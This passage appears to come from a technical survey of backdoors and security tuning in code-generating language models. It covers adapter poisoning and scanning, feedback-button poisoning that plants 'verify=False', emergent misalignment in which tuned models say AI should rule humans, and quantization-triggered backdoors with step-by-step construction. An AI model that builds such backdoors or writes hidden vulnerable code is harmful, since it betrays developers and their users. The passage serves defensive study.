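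In the four main tests, none of which involved coding, blending the two adapters in fixed proportions gave nearly the same ASR as CBA's ranking by importance when the poisoned adapter had a high weight. CBA's advantage was fewer false triggers. For an adapter that masks personal details, for example, the false trigger rate was 18.2% with CBA and 31.9% with fixed proportions.

### Poison in the base model

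The attacker may instead publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, which the victim trusts and tunes with PEFT on clean data. The base weights stay frozen, so the backdoor remains in them, and detaching the adapter restores the poisoned model exactly. The adapter could neutralise the backdoor only by learning to cancel it, but the victim's data contains no triggers to learn from.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested backdoors planted in the base models of text classifiers. After PEFT, the backdoors still succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and they survived better than after full fine-tuning. The paper's defence relies on this persistence. It uses PEFT to train a second copy of the model on examples with randomly assigned labels. This copy makes low-confidence predictions on ordinary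 inputs, but the backdoor still produces very high confidence on triggered ones, so high confidence marks an input as suspicious.

Those tests used ordinary English text. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that backdoors planted in pre-trained code models still worked after victims fine-tuned the models for particular tasks. Because these backdoors survived full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, PEFT on clean data seems unlikely to be safer by default. However, some forms of PEFT can weaken a backdoor when a defender designs them to.

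### Scanning an adapter before use

A user with a suspicious adapter can run it on test inputs or examine its weights. Lelle tried both on 34 adapters for Qwen 1.5B, of which four were clean and 30 were poisoned with 15 to 24 examples each.

The behavioural test puts a range of phrases in front of known injections and records how often each phrase makes the model call them benign. If $r_p$ is that rate for phrase $p$, and there are $m$ phrases, the main score is

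$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

The first score is the gap between the best phrase's success rate and the average rate across the phrases tested. It is large when one phrase works far better than the rest. For an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked 53% of the time and the average was 9%, a gap of 0.44. The gap for a clean adapter was about 0.02. The second score, the average rate alone, detects backdoors that respond to many phrases.

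When the phrases included any RFC citation, both scores separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. Without an RFC citation, the gap score caught 25 of the 30 and the average score caught 26, with no false alarms. The adapters they missed had weak backdoors. The same cut-off of 0.025 also correctly classified seven adapters on Qwen 7B and four on Llama 1B.

The method did not reliably detect the longer "system override" trigger when the test included no similar phrase. The gap was then no larger for two of the three poisoned adapters than for a clean one. That clean adapter also scored 0.031 on the fuller set of phrases, above the cut-off, so it would have been wrongly flagged. Lelle says the cut-off transfers well and does not comment on this case. Four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable cut-off.

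The weight scan does not run the model at all. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it computes the size of the change, adjusted for the size of the matrix:

$$n_j = \frac{\lVert B_j A_j \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_j k_j}}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $d_j$ and $k_j$ are the numbers of rows and columns. The score is the standard deviation of $n_j$ over the model's 196 adapted matrices. On Qwen 1.5B, it separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, in under a second on an ordinary processor. But the highest clean score (1.052 × 10⁻⁴) was only slightly below the lowest poisoned score (1.062 × 10⁻⁴).

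That margin disappeared on the 7B model. The test's AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.0 to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. The best of the 19 weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. A different statistic worked on Llama 1B, though only three clean and three poisoned adapters were available. Even on Qwen 1.5B, the cut-off for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A user would need several clean adapters with the same base model and rank, probably trained in a similar way, and most users have none.

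Attackers can also design adapters to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues tested their four main adapters against PEFTGuard, a trained detector that analyzes adapter weights, and it classified every poisoned one as clean. LLMScan, which analyzes the model's internal computation, did better, with accuracy ranging from 48.5% to 79.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. Chen and colleagues did not report results for the SQL adapter.

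Defenders can also try to repair a backdoored adapter. Liu and colleagues (2024) merged a backdoored mathematics adapter with a defensive one trained on harmless answers to triggered questions. This cut the rate of Amazon mentions from 92.5% to 75%, and further with twice the data, but the defender has to know the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposed a repair for finished adapters and tested it against five attacks with triggers such as the word "BadMagic".

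The behavioural test is probably the easier one to adapt for code generators. Lelle's version counts wrong labels, but a generator's output would have to go through a vulnerability scanner. The tester would also have to try formatting styles and kinds of task, as well as odd phrases.

### Poisoned feedback from ordinary users

Companies also tune their models on user feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has only those buttons and a text box. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, so they must get the model to produce a bad answer before they can upvote it. To do this, they ask the model to flip a coin and give a good answer on heads and a bad one on tails, then upvote the bad answer when it comes up.

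For code, the good answer was a normal Python web request. The bad one added `verify=False`, which turns off the check that the server is genuine and lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. The researchers simulated a feedback log of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and used it to tune Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023, with LoRA and KTO. KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

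Afterwards the model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice questions. Each question had two options, so this is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and it is evidence of an attack only to the extent that the model had preferred the secure option before. The open-ended test is more worrying, because the model wrote the vulnerable pattern in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed.

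Insecure code was easier to instil than false facts. With the same amount of poison, the model picked false statements about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, but did not repeat them in open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code is easier to instil because the model has already learned the pattern, so the attack only has to make it more likely. The attack was much weaker with DPO, another common training method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. With DPO, the false statements appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The researchers conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to one method, but the choice of method seems to matter a great deal.

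In tests on fake financial news, mixing poisoned examples with many ordinary ones offered little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. A provider could still screen out prompts that dictate both answers and limit the weight of any one account's votes.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

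Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant's reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

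The effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code. Tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did tuning on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. One explanation is that learning to give flawed code to unsuspecting users makes a model more likely to act like someone who would do that. The effect was weaker in open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, tuned with LoRA, gave harmful answers about 5% of the time.

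In another version of the experiment, the training code was insecure only when a trigger was present. The resulting model gave harmful answers to the general questions about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it. A backdoor meant only to produce vulnerable code could therefore have much wider effects, and ordinary tests would miss them.

Later work reproduced the effect with other data and smaller adapters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter produced it in a larger model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that further tuning on a few hundred harmless examples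 largely restored normal behaviour. Anyone checking a code adapter, or tuning a model on vulnerable code for research, should therefore test it on ordinary conversation as well as on programs.

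## Tuning a small set of parameters to make generated code safer

The methods that put a backdoor into an adapter can also train a code generator to write safer code. Researchers report large gains, but their size depends heavily on how the researchers measure security.

### A prefix that steers the model

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which applies prefix tuning to security. SVEN trains two prefixes together, one to steer the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each is about 0.1% of the size of the model, and the user attaches only the one they want.

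The training data come from security fixes on GitHub. Each fix supplies a vulnerable version of a function and a secure one. In one example, a function puts a visitor's text straight into a web page, and the fix first passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any scripts in it harmless. Everything else in the function stays the same, so only the added call teaches the model about security. SVEN marks each token with $m_t = 1$ if the fix changed it and $m_t = 0$ if not, and applies different loss terms to the two regions:

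$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_c(x_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{p_c(x_t)}{p_c(x_t) + p_{\bar{c}}(x_t)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}(p_c \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p_c$ is the model's prediction with the prefix that matches the program (secure or vulnerable), $p_{\bar{c}}$ is the prediction with the opposite prefix, and $p$ is the prediction with no prefix. The first term makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix. The second increases their probability under the matching prefix relative to the opposite one. If both prefixes give `escape` a probability of 0.6, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the vulnerable prefix instead gives it 0.1, the loss falls to 0.15. The third term penalises any departure from the original model on the unchanged code, so that the prefix does not damage the model's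 general ability to program.

He and Vechev checked their 803 pairs of programs by hand. Training on an unchecked set 19 times as large gave worse results, because many commits that look like security fixes change something else. They tested SVEN on 18 short programming tasks covering nine weaknesses, and used CodeQL to decide which completions were secure. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix and 92.3% with the secure one. For example, in a task that reads a file from a safe folder, the secure prefix made the model use a function that rejects paths leading out of the folder. Writing "The following code is secure" in a comment did not have this effect.

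The vulnerable prefix lowered the rate to 36.8%. He and Vechev point out that someone could build this prefix into an open model and redistribute it. Such a model would need no trigger to write vulnerable code, so an ordinary security test would expose it more easily than a backdoor, but a test of programming skill might not. Without a prefix, the model solved 14.0% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 12.5% with the vulnerable prefix and 11.7% with the secure one. He and Vechev describe these scores as close, although the secure prefix reduced first-attempt successes by about a sixth.

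SVEN also helped less on weaknesses outside its training data. The secure rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four new weaknesses, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of thirteen.

### Teaching security along with other skills

SVEN adds security to a finished model. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, add it during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow users' requests. Their method, SafeCoder, mixes ordinary instructions and answers with security examples, each of which pairs one instruction with a secure program $o^{\text{sec}}$ and a vulnerable program $o^{\text{vul}}$. Ordinary examples use the usual loss. Security examples use

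$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log p(o_t^{\text{sec}}) \;-\; \sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\big(1 - p(o_t^{\text{vul}})\big)$$

The masks again select the tokens on which the two programs differ. In one pair, the secure program generates a 2048-bit encryption key, while the vulnerable one generates a 1024-bit key, which is too short. The second term is 2.30 if the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore discourages the vulnerable choice directly as well as rewarding the secure one. Removing the second term lowered the secure rate of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 90.9% to 79.0%.

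Good training examples for security are scarce. Jingxuan He and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits, used CodeQL to confirm which ones removed a vulnerability, and had 465 examples left after cleaning. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268 examples, covering 25 weaknesses in six languages.

The SafeCoder experiments covered six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 60 tasks, using LoRA for the three 7-billion-parameter models and full fine-tuning for the rest. With SafeCoder, the models wrote secure code about 90% of the time. CodeLlama-7B reached 91.2%, compared with 66.6% after the same instruction tuning without security examples, and its HumanEval score fell by less than a point. SafeCoder did little against weaknesses missing from the training data. It raised Mistral-7B's share of secure code by almost ten points, but left CodeLlama-7B's and Phi-2's nearly unchanged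 and lowered StarCoder-1B's by four points.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out that a team also has to repeat the training for each new model family. Swapping the secure and vulnerable programs trains a model to write insecure code instead, and some attacks on quantized models exploit this.

### Secure code that does not work

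The SVEN and SafeCoder papers measured security on one set of tasks and programming ability on another. A model could therefore raise its security score by leaving out the risky part of a task, and neither test would reveal the omission.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested the same programs for both security and correctness. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two other methods to five open models, using more than 2,300 Python tasks with unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right results). A program counted as a success only if it passed every unit test and none of three scanners found a flaw. On BigCodeBench, the 1,140 tasks that came with their own unit tests, both SVEN and SafeCoder scored lower than the original models.

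The results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite help explain why. In 47% of the tasks where the original model had written working but insecure code, SVEN produced code that passed the scanners but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues read these 69 programs and found that in three quarters of them the vulnerable lines were missing and nothing had replaced them. SafeCoder caused the same kind of failure in 14% of such tasks.

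The scanners were unreliable too. CodeQL, which the SVEN and SafeCoder papers relied on, passed nearly all the code from every model, including the untuned ones, while the scanners Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25% lower for most models. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample of SVEN's output by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs. CodeQL found two of them, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Language models were no better as judges because they flagged too much code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged every program in the sample, including the 21 secure ones.

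*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. On 67 Python tasks, CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's expected outputs and 64.8% of SafeCoder's as secure. The paper's final scores, which count only programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests, are 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder. These scores cannot be right, because the paper also reports that only 5.8% of SVEN's outputs and 3.0% of SafeCoder's passed the unit tests, and the final scores can't be higher than that. The published scores almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts alone. The comparison also includes no untuned models, so it cannot show whether the tuning helped or did harm.

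Tessa and colleagues also reworded the comments in the prompts. Turning instructions into a beginner's questions lowered SVEN's secure rate, as measured by CodeQL, by about nine points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 86.3%. Reversing the security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered SVEN's rate by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8. The second test is harder to interpret because a model that drops the validation is following the instruction in the comment.

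In a position paper, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, name five problems that recur in this research:

- The prompts are cooperative and well written, unlike many that real users and attackers type.
- Researchers test security and function separately.
- They treat the verdict of a static analysis tool as the truth.
- Each group uses its own tasks and scanners, so nobody can compare an 80% from one paper with an 80% from another.
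- The work inherits wider faults of language-model research, such as test problems that leak into training data and small models that stand in for large ones.

In one cited result, SVEN's secure rate fell from 71.91% to 29.14% once the code also had to work. Newer benchmarks such as CWEval test security and functionality together. CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages and covers 31 weaknesses. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) is one study that uses it.

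### Seven tuning methods on eight models

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of PEFT methods for secure code. They tuned eight code generators with 1 to 16 billion parameters, using LoRA, QLoRA, prefix tuning, prompt tuning, (IA)³, SVEN and P-tuning. P-tuning is a relative of prompt tuning in which a small neural network produces the trained vectors.

The training set contained 140,668 Python snippets from GitHub. Most had passed the scanners Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk, and three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing 17,907 snippets that the scanners had flagged. Every method except SVEN, which kept its own loss terms, trained the model to predict this secure code, without vulnerable examples for contrast.

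For the test, each model answered 81 prompts about 13 weaknesses at six sampling temperatures, giving 486 snippets for every combination of model and method. The main score is the share of all snippets that both compile and pass the scanners:

$$\text{overall secure rate} = \frac{\text{compiled}}{\text{generated}} \times \frac{\text{compiled and secure}}{\text{compiled}}$$

The averages in the table give each of the eight models equal weight.

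| Method | Average overall secure rate | CodeGen2 16B | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 51.2% | 67.3% | – |
| LoRA | 56.3% | 74.5% | 7 of 8 |
| QLoRA | 49.7% | 73.9% | 3 of 8 |
| Prefix tuning | 62.3% | 79.2% | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt tuning | 64.8% | 80.9% | 8 of 8 |
| P-tuning | 57.4% | 77.4% | 8 of 8 |
| (IA)³ | 51.1% | 74.7% | 2 of 8 |
| SVEN | 60.7% | 72.4% | 8 of 8 |

Prompt tuning performed best on every model except CrystalCoder, where prefix tuning did slightly better. The best result was on CodeGen2 16B, where prompt tuning raised the rate from 67.28% to 80.86%. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained vectors in the input steer a model towards secure patterns more flexibly than weight changes do.

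But about half of that 13.6-point gain came from more snippets compiling, rather than from compiled snippets being more secure. Before tuning, 422 of the 486 snippets compiled and 327 of these were secure. Afterwards, 464 compiled and 393 were secure. If the share of compiled snippets that were secure had stayed the same, the number of secure snippets would still have risen to about 360. LoRA's gain on this model came almost entirely from more snippets compiling, since 77.5% of compiled snippets were secure before tuning and 77.7% after it.

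The effect also varied by type of weakness. Lee and colleagues report that prompt and prefix tuning reduced operating system command injection (CWE-78) and SQL injection (CWE-89) by about 92%, but barely reduced path traversal (CWE-22) and hard-coded credentials (CWE-798). They argue that injection flaws follow recognisable patterns, whereas a path or a password is an arbitrary string whose danger depends on the rest of the program.

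That cannot be the whole explanation, because SVEN's secure prefix raised the share of secure code to nearly 100% on one of its two path traversal tests. SVEN was trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, which showed exactly which call to replace. Training on secure code alone may not make this clear.

Prompt tuning raised the first-attempt score on HumanEval, a test of general programming ability, for all eight models. CodeLlama 7B, for example, rose from 35.1% to 37.9%. QLoRA lowered the score for all eight, and CodeGen2 16B fell from 19.9% to 16.6%. In Java, prompt tuning again did best on CodeLlama, but it raised the overall secure rate by only 4.7 points, from 51.9% to 56.6%, compared with 16.7 points in Python.

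The study by Lee and colleagues has several of the pitfalls that Tessa and colleagues list. Lee and colleagues tested security and function on different tasks. They also used the same scanners to choose the training code and to score the results, so a model could do well by learning what those scanners accept. Their models date from 2022 and 2023, and they left out DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, partly because the tuning software did not yet support them well.

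### How much is due to temperature

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a generator picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lee and colleagues found that temperature affected the secure rate more than any tuning method. The table shows overall secure rates at these two temperatures, each calculated from 81 snippets.

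| Model | Temperature 0, untuned | Temperature 0, prompt tuning | Temperature 1, untuned | Temperature 1, prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 27.2% | 19.8% | 42.0% | 67.9% |
| CodeGen2 1B | 42.0% | 29.6% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| CodeGen2 7B | 30.9% | 30.9% | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| CodeGen2 16B | 35.8% | 46.9% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 34.6% | 27.2% | 76.5% | 86.4% |
| CrystalCoder 7B | 27.2% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 82.7% |
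| CodeT5+ 6B | 27.2% | 24.7% | 64.2% | 82.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.0% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 86.4% |

At temperature 0, prompt tuning made six of the eight models less secure and helped only one. At 0.2, where Lee and colleagues measured first-attempt HumanEval scores, it added less than three points on average. Most of its advantage appears at high temperatures.

The abstract reports a best score of 87.65% and equates this to about 203,700 fewer vulnerable snippets per million. That number compares the tuned CodeGen2 16B at its best temperature with the untuned model across all six temperatures. At temperature 1, the untuned model scored 80.17%, so tuning accounts for only about 75,000 fewer vulnerable snippets per million. This smaller difference comes from six snippets out of 81, and chance could easily produce it.

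The two sets of results also disagree. The 486 snippets come from 81 prompts at six temperatures, so a model's six rates should average to its overall rate. For CodeGen2 16B, they average 62.3% without tuning and 71.4% with prompt tuning, but the overall rates are given as 67.3% and 80.9%. Using the averages, the gain is about nine points.

Lee and colleagues argue that a higher temperature makes code safer because it lets the model produce rarer, safer patterns instead of repeating the most common code in its training data, which is often insecure. The earlier studies did not find this benefit. He and Vechev found that temperature made little difference to the untuned CodeGen and that SVEN's secure prefix worked better at low temperatures. He and colleagues found that temperature hardly affected SafeCoder.

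One possible reason is that models complete less of the task at higher temperatures, which leaves less code for the scanners to flag. However, Lee and colleagues read 200 outputs generated at temperature 1 and judged that 94.5% did what the prompt asked. That share is surprisingly high for models that solved 10% to 38% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Running unit tests on the code generated from the security prompts would settle the question.

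### The same approach in C

*Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a conference poster from an overlapping research group. It tests prompt and prefix tuning on C, where many flaws involve memory. The researchers took 37,540 vulnerable C files, repaired them with automatic rules such as adding a check after each memory allocation, and kept the 33,975 that then passed a CodeQL scan. The table shows how many of 68 answers compiled and how many of those CodeQL classified as secure.

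| Model | Untuned | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | 22 of 39 | 25 of 39 | 21 of 36 |
| CodeGen 6B | 10 of 21 | 27 of 38 | 18 of 35 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 19 of 35 | 26 of 30 | 43 of 54 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 20 of 32 | 36 of 52 | 36 of 51 |

Prompt tuning did better than prefix tuning on the CodeGen models, but on StarCoder2 7B prefix tuning produced far more programs that were secure, mainly because more of its code compiled. The largest model gained almost nothing, which Chae and colleagues think may be due to too little training data or unsuitable settings. They did not test whether the programs worked.

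Later work tunes even fewer parameters and chooses them for their role in security. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, ask a model to judge whether code is secure and measure how strongly the error depends on each neuron's parameters:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right]$$

Thang and colleagues select the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, group those that behave alike, and train one shared update for each group. Across six models, the tuned versions produced up to 2.5 times as much secure code as the untuned ones, and the method changed less than 1/4,700 as many parameters as full fine-tuning. They aim to prevent accidental flaws in normal use and do not address deliberate attacks.

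### Tuning a model that someone has poisoned

Lee and colleagues tested their secure snippets against an attack called TrojanPuzzle, which teaches a model an insecure call without writing it out in full. They poisoned CodeGen 6B with TrojanPuzzle, then tuned the poisoned model on the snippets. The table shows the number of vulnerable answers to triggered prompts, with nine prompts for each weakness. Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, which can let an attacker run code.

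| Tuning after poisoning | Path traversal (CWE-22) | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Total of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| LoRA | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| QLoRA | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Prefix tuning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Prompt tuning | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| P-tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (IA)³ | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
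| SVEN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The fall from 19 to 7 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between 7 and 11 is not, so this test doesn't show that prompt tuning is a better defence than LoRA. The test also covered only one poisoned model, and repeating the poisoning might have given different counts.

No method reduced SQL injection, and with four of them the number of vulnerable answers rose. With nine prompts, a rise from three to four means little. But prompt and prefix tuning had reduced SQL injection, one of two weaknesses, by about 92% in the main experiment. Their failure here suggests either that the tuning did not overcome the backdoor or that nine prompts are too few to tell.

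The experiment also lacks an unpoisoned model for comparison. On the ordinary security prompts, CodeGen 6B without poison or tuning wrote code that compiled but failed the scanners in 87 of 486 cases, or 18%. At that rate, 36 prompts would yield six or seven vulnerable answers without a backdoor. This is only a rough estimate because the prompts are different, but the seven vulnerable answers left after prompt tuning could be ordinary mistakes, as could some of the original 19. Running each prompt with and without its trigger, before and after tuning, would show whether tuning weakened the backdoor or just made the model's code safer in general.

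These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that backdoors in text classifiers mostly survived PEFT. In one of their tests on film reviews, a backdoor in the language model LLaMA still worked nearly every time after LoRA or prompt tuning, but full fine-tuning cut its success rate to 14%. Both studies used prompt tuning, so the choice of method does not explain the difference.

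The training data probably explains the difference. The triggers Zhao and colleagues used included a rare string, "mn", and a fixed sentence about watching a film, which clean reviews almost never contain. TrojanPuzzle's prompts are ordinary programming tasks, and secure Python code from GitHub is likely to include similar tasks completed with the safe call. TrojanPuzzle's backdoor was also weaker before tuning, succeeding on 19 of 36 prompts, compared with almost 100% for Zhao and colleagues' backdoors.

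Training on secure examples that contain the trigger does not always remove a backdoor. Tran and colleagues tried to clean their poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B by tuning it on about 8,000 scripts. Roughly 1,500 of these were in Yapf, the style that triggered the backdoor, but the attack's success rate fell only slightly. Lee and colleagues trained on more than 17 times as much secure code, against a weaker backdoor. Tuning Tran's poisoned model on the larger set would show whether the amount of secure code matters.

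## Models that turn harmful only after quantization or pruning

Something in the input, such as a phrase or a formatting style, normally triggers a backdoor. An attacker can also publish a model that becomes harmful only when someone compresses it. The full-precision model writes secure code and passes its users' checks, but a compressed copy on a developer's laptop writes vulnerable code without any trigger in the prompt.

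According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the attack works if testers check the model's security at full precision, users later quantize it on their own hardware, its quality scores stay normal, and the harm looks like an ordinary limitation of the model. Vulnerable code easily meets the last condition because code generators write some even without an attack.

### Room inside the rounding

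In the earlier 8-bit example, with weights 0.10, −0.42 and 1.27, any value from 0.095 to 0.105 is stored as 10. Changing 0.10 to 0.104 therefore alters the full-precision model but leaves the quantized one unchanged. One such change has no noticeable effect on the full-precision model's behavior, but a code generator has billions of weights, and nearly all of them can be changed slightly without changing their quantized values.

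Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that this room is large enough for the two versions of a model to behave very differently. Suppose the largest weight in a group has absolute value $s$, and the format allows the levels $a_1 < a_2 < \dots$ between −1 and 1. A weight $w$ that rounds to level $a_j$ can then lie anywhere in the interval

$$s \cdot \frac{a_{j-1} + a_j}{2} \;<\; w \;<\; s \cdot \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}$$

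With $s = 1.27$ and levels at multiples of 1/127, this gives a range of 0.095 to 0.105 for the first weight. The largest weight, 1.27, has to stay fixed because it sets the scale. Using fewer bits widens this range. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, it is 18 times as wide, since everything from about 0.09 to 0.27 rounds to the same value as 0.10.

The attack has three stages. The attacker first fine-tunes the model until it behaves harmfully both at full precision and after quantization. They then compute, for each weight, the interval of values that round to the same quantized value. Finally, they fine-tune the model towards good behaviour, and after each step they move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. This last stage repairs the full-precision model but not the quantized one, because every weight still rounds to the same value as in the harmful model. To cover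 several quantization formats, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of its intervals for those formats.

The intervals are not guaranteed to contain a well-behaved model, so the attacker has to find out by trying. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the two rounds of tuning took about three hours on data-centre hardware, and computing the intervals took up to half an hour more. The method came from earlier work on small image classifiers, but Egashira and colleagues dropped a slow component, which cut the repair of a 1-billion-parameter model from 41 hours to under an hour and a half. When they repaired the same model without the interval constraints, the quantized version became safe too.

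### Secure at full precision, vulnerable at 8 bits

In the code experiment, the harmful stage used the security tuning method SafeCoder with its secure and vulnerable examples swapped, and the repair stage used SafeCoder as intended. The researchers attacked the general-purpose model Phi-2 and three sizes of StarCoder. They targeted the 8-bit format LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats FP4 and NF4 at once. All three formats belong to a popular Hugging Face library, and users often apply them to downloaded models themselves.

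The tests covered four weaknesses in Python: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The researchers sampled 100 programs for each test case, discarded those that did not parse or compile, and ran CodeQL on the rest. The table shows the percentage of programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerability.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
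|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

The attacked StarCoder-3B wrote vulnerable code 97.2% of the time when quantized to 8 bits, although at full precision it was safer than the original model. At full precision, three of the four attacked models had better security scores than the originals, which an attacker could advertise as a reason to download them.

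The attack changed the models' coding ability little at full precision. First-attempt scores on the HumanEval programming problems rose by about three points for the StarCoder models and fell from 51.3% to 48.7% for Phi-2. In 8-bit form, however, the attacked Phi-2 solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary 8-bit Phi-2, and StarCoder-7B lost three points in the same comparison. StarCoder-3B, where the attack was most successful, lost nothing, so users could not rely on a drop in quality to reveal an attack.

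Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL misses many flaws. Missed flaws make a model look safer than it is, so the good scores at full precision are more doubtful than the bad ones after quantization. The experiment also tested only the four weaknesses that the attackers had trained on, so it doesn't show how the quantized models handle others.

The distribution of a model's weights affects how much an attacker can hide in it. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1B, which makes the quantization scale larger and the intervals almost twice as wide. The security gap between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1B. Targeting FP4 alone on StarCoder-1B, instead of all three formats, raised the full-precision security score from 79.8% to 94.9%, because the intervals available to the repair were wider.

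### Formats that choose their own scale

Many people who run models at home use llama.cpp or ollama, two programs built around a file format called GGUF. Its most popular quantization methods, the k-quants, seemed safe from this attack because they do not take the scale from the largest weight. They search for the scale and offset that reproduce each small group of weights best:

$$\min_{\text{scale},\,\text{offset}}\; \sum_i v_i \big(x_i - (\text{scale} \cdot q_i + \text{offset})\big)^2$$

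Here $x_i$ is a weight, $q_i$ is the integer that represents it, and $v_i$ is the importance of its error. Every weight in the group influences the result, so changing one can shift the scale and change how all the others round. An attacker can therefore no longer compute a separate, exact interval for each weight.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using approximate intervals instead of exact ones. The attack quantizes the harmful model once and measures the error in each weight. If 0.10 comes back as 0.12, the repair may move that weight anywhere between 0.10 and 0.12. Moving it towards 0.12 reduces the error that the algorithm minimises, so the algorithm is unlikely to choose another scale. The attack also freezes the weights that most influence the scales, which leaves between 75% and 82% of the weights free to change.

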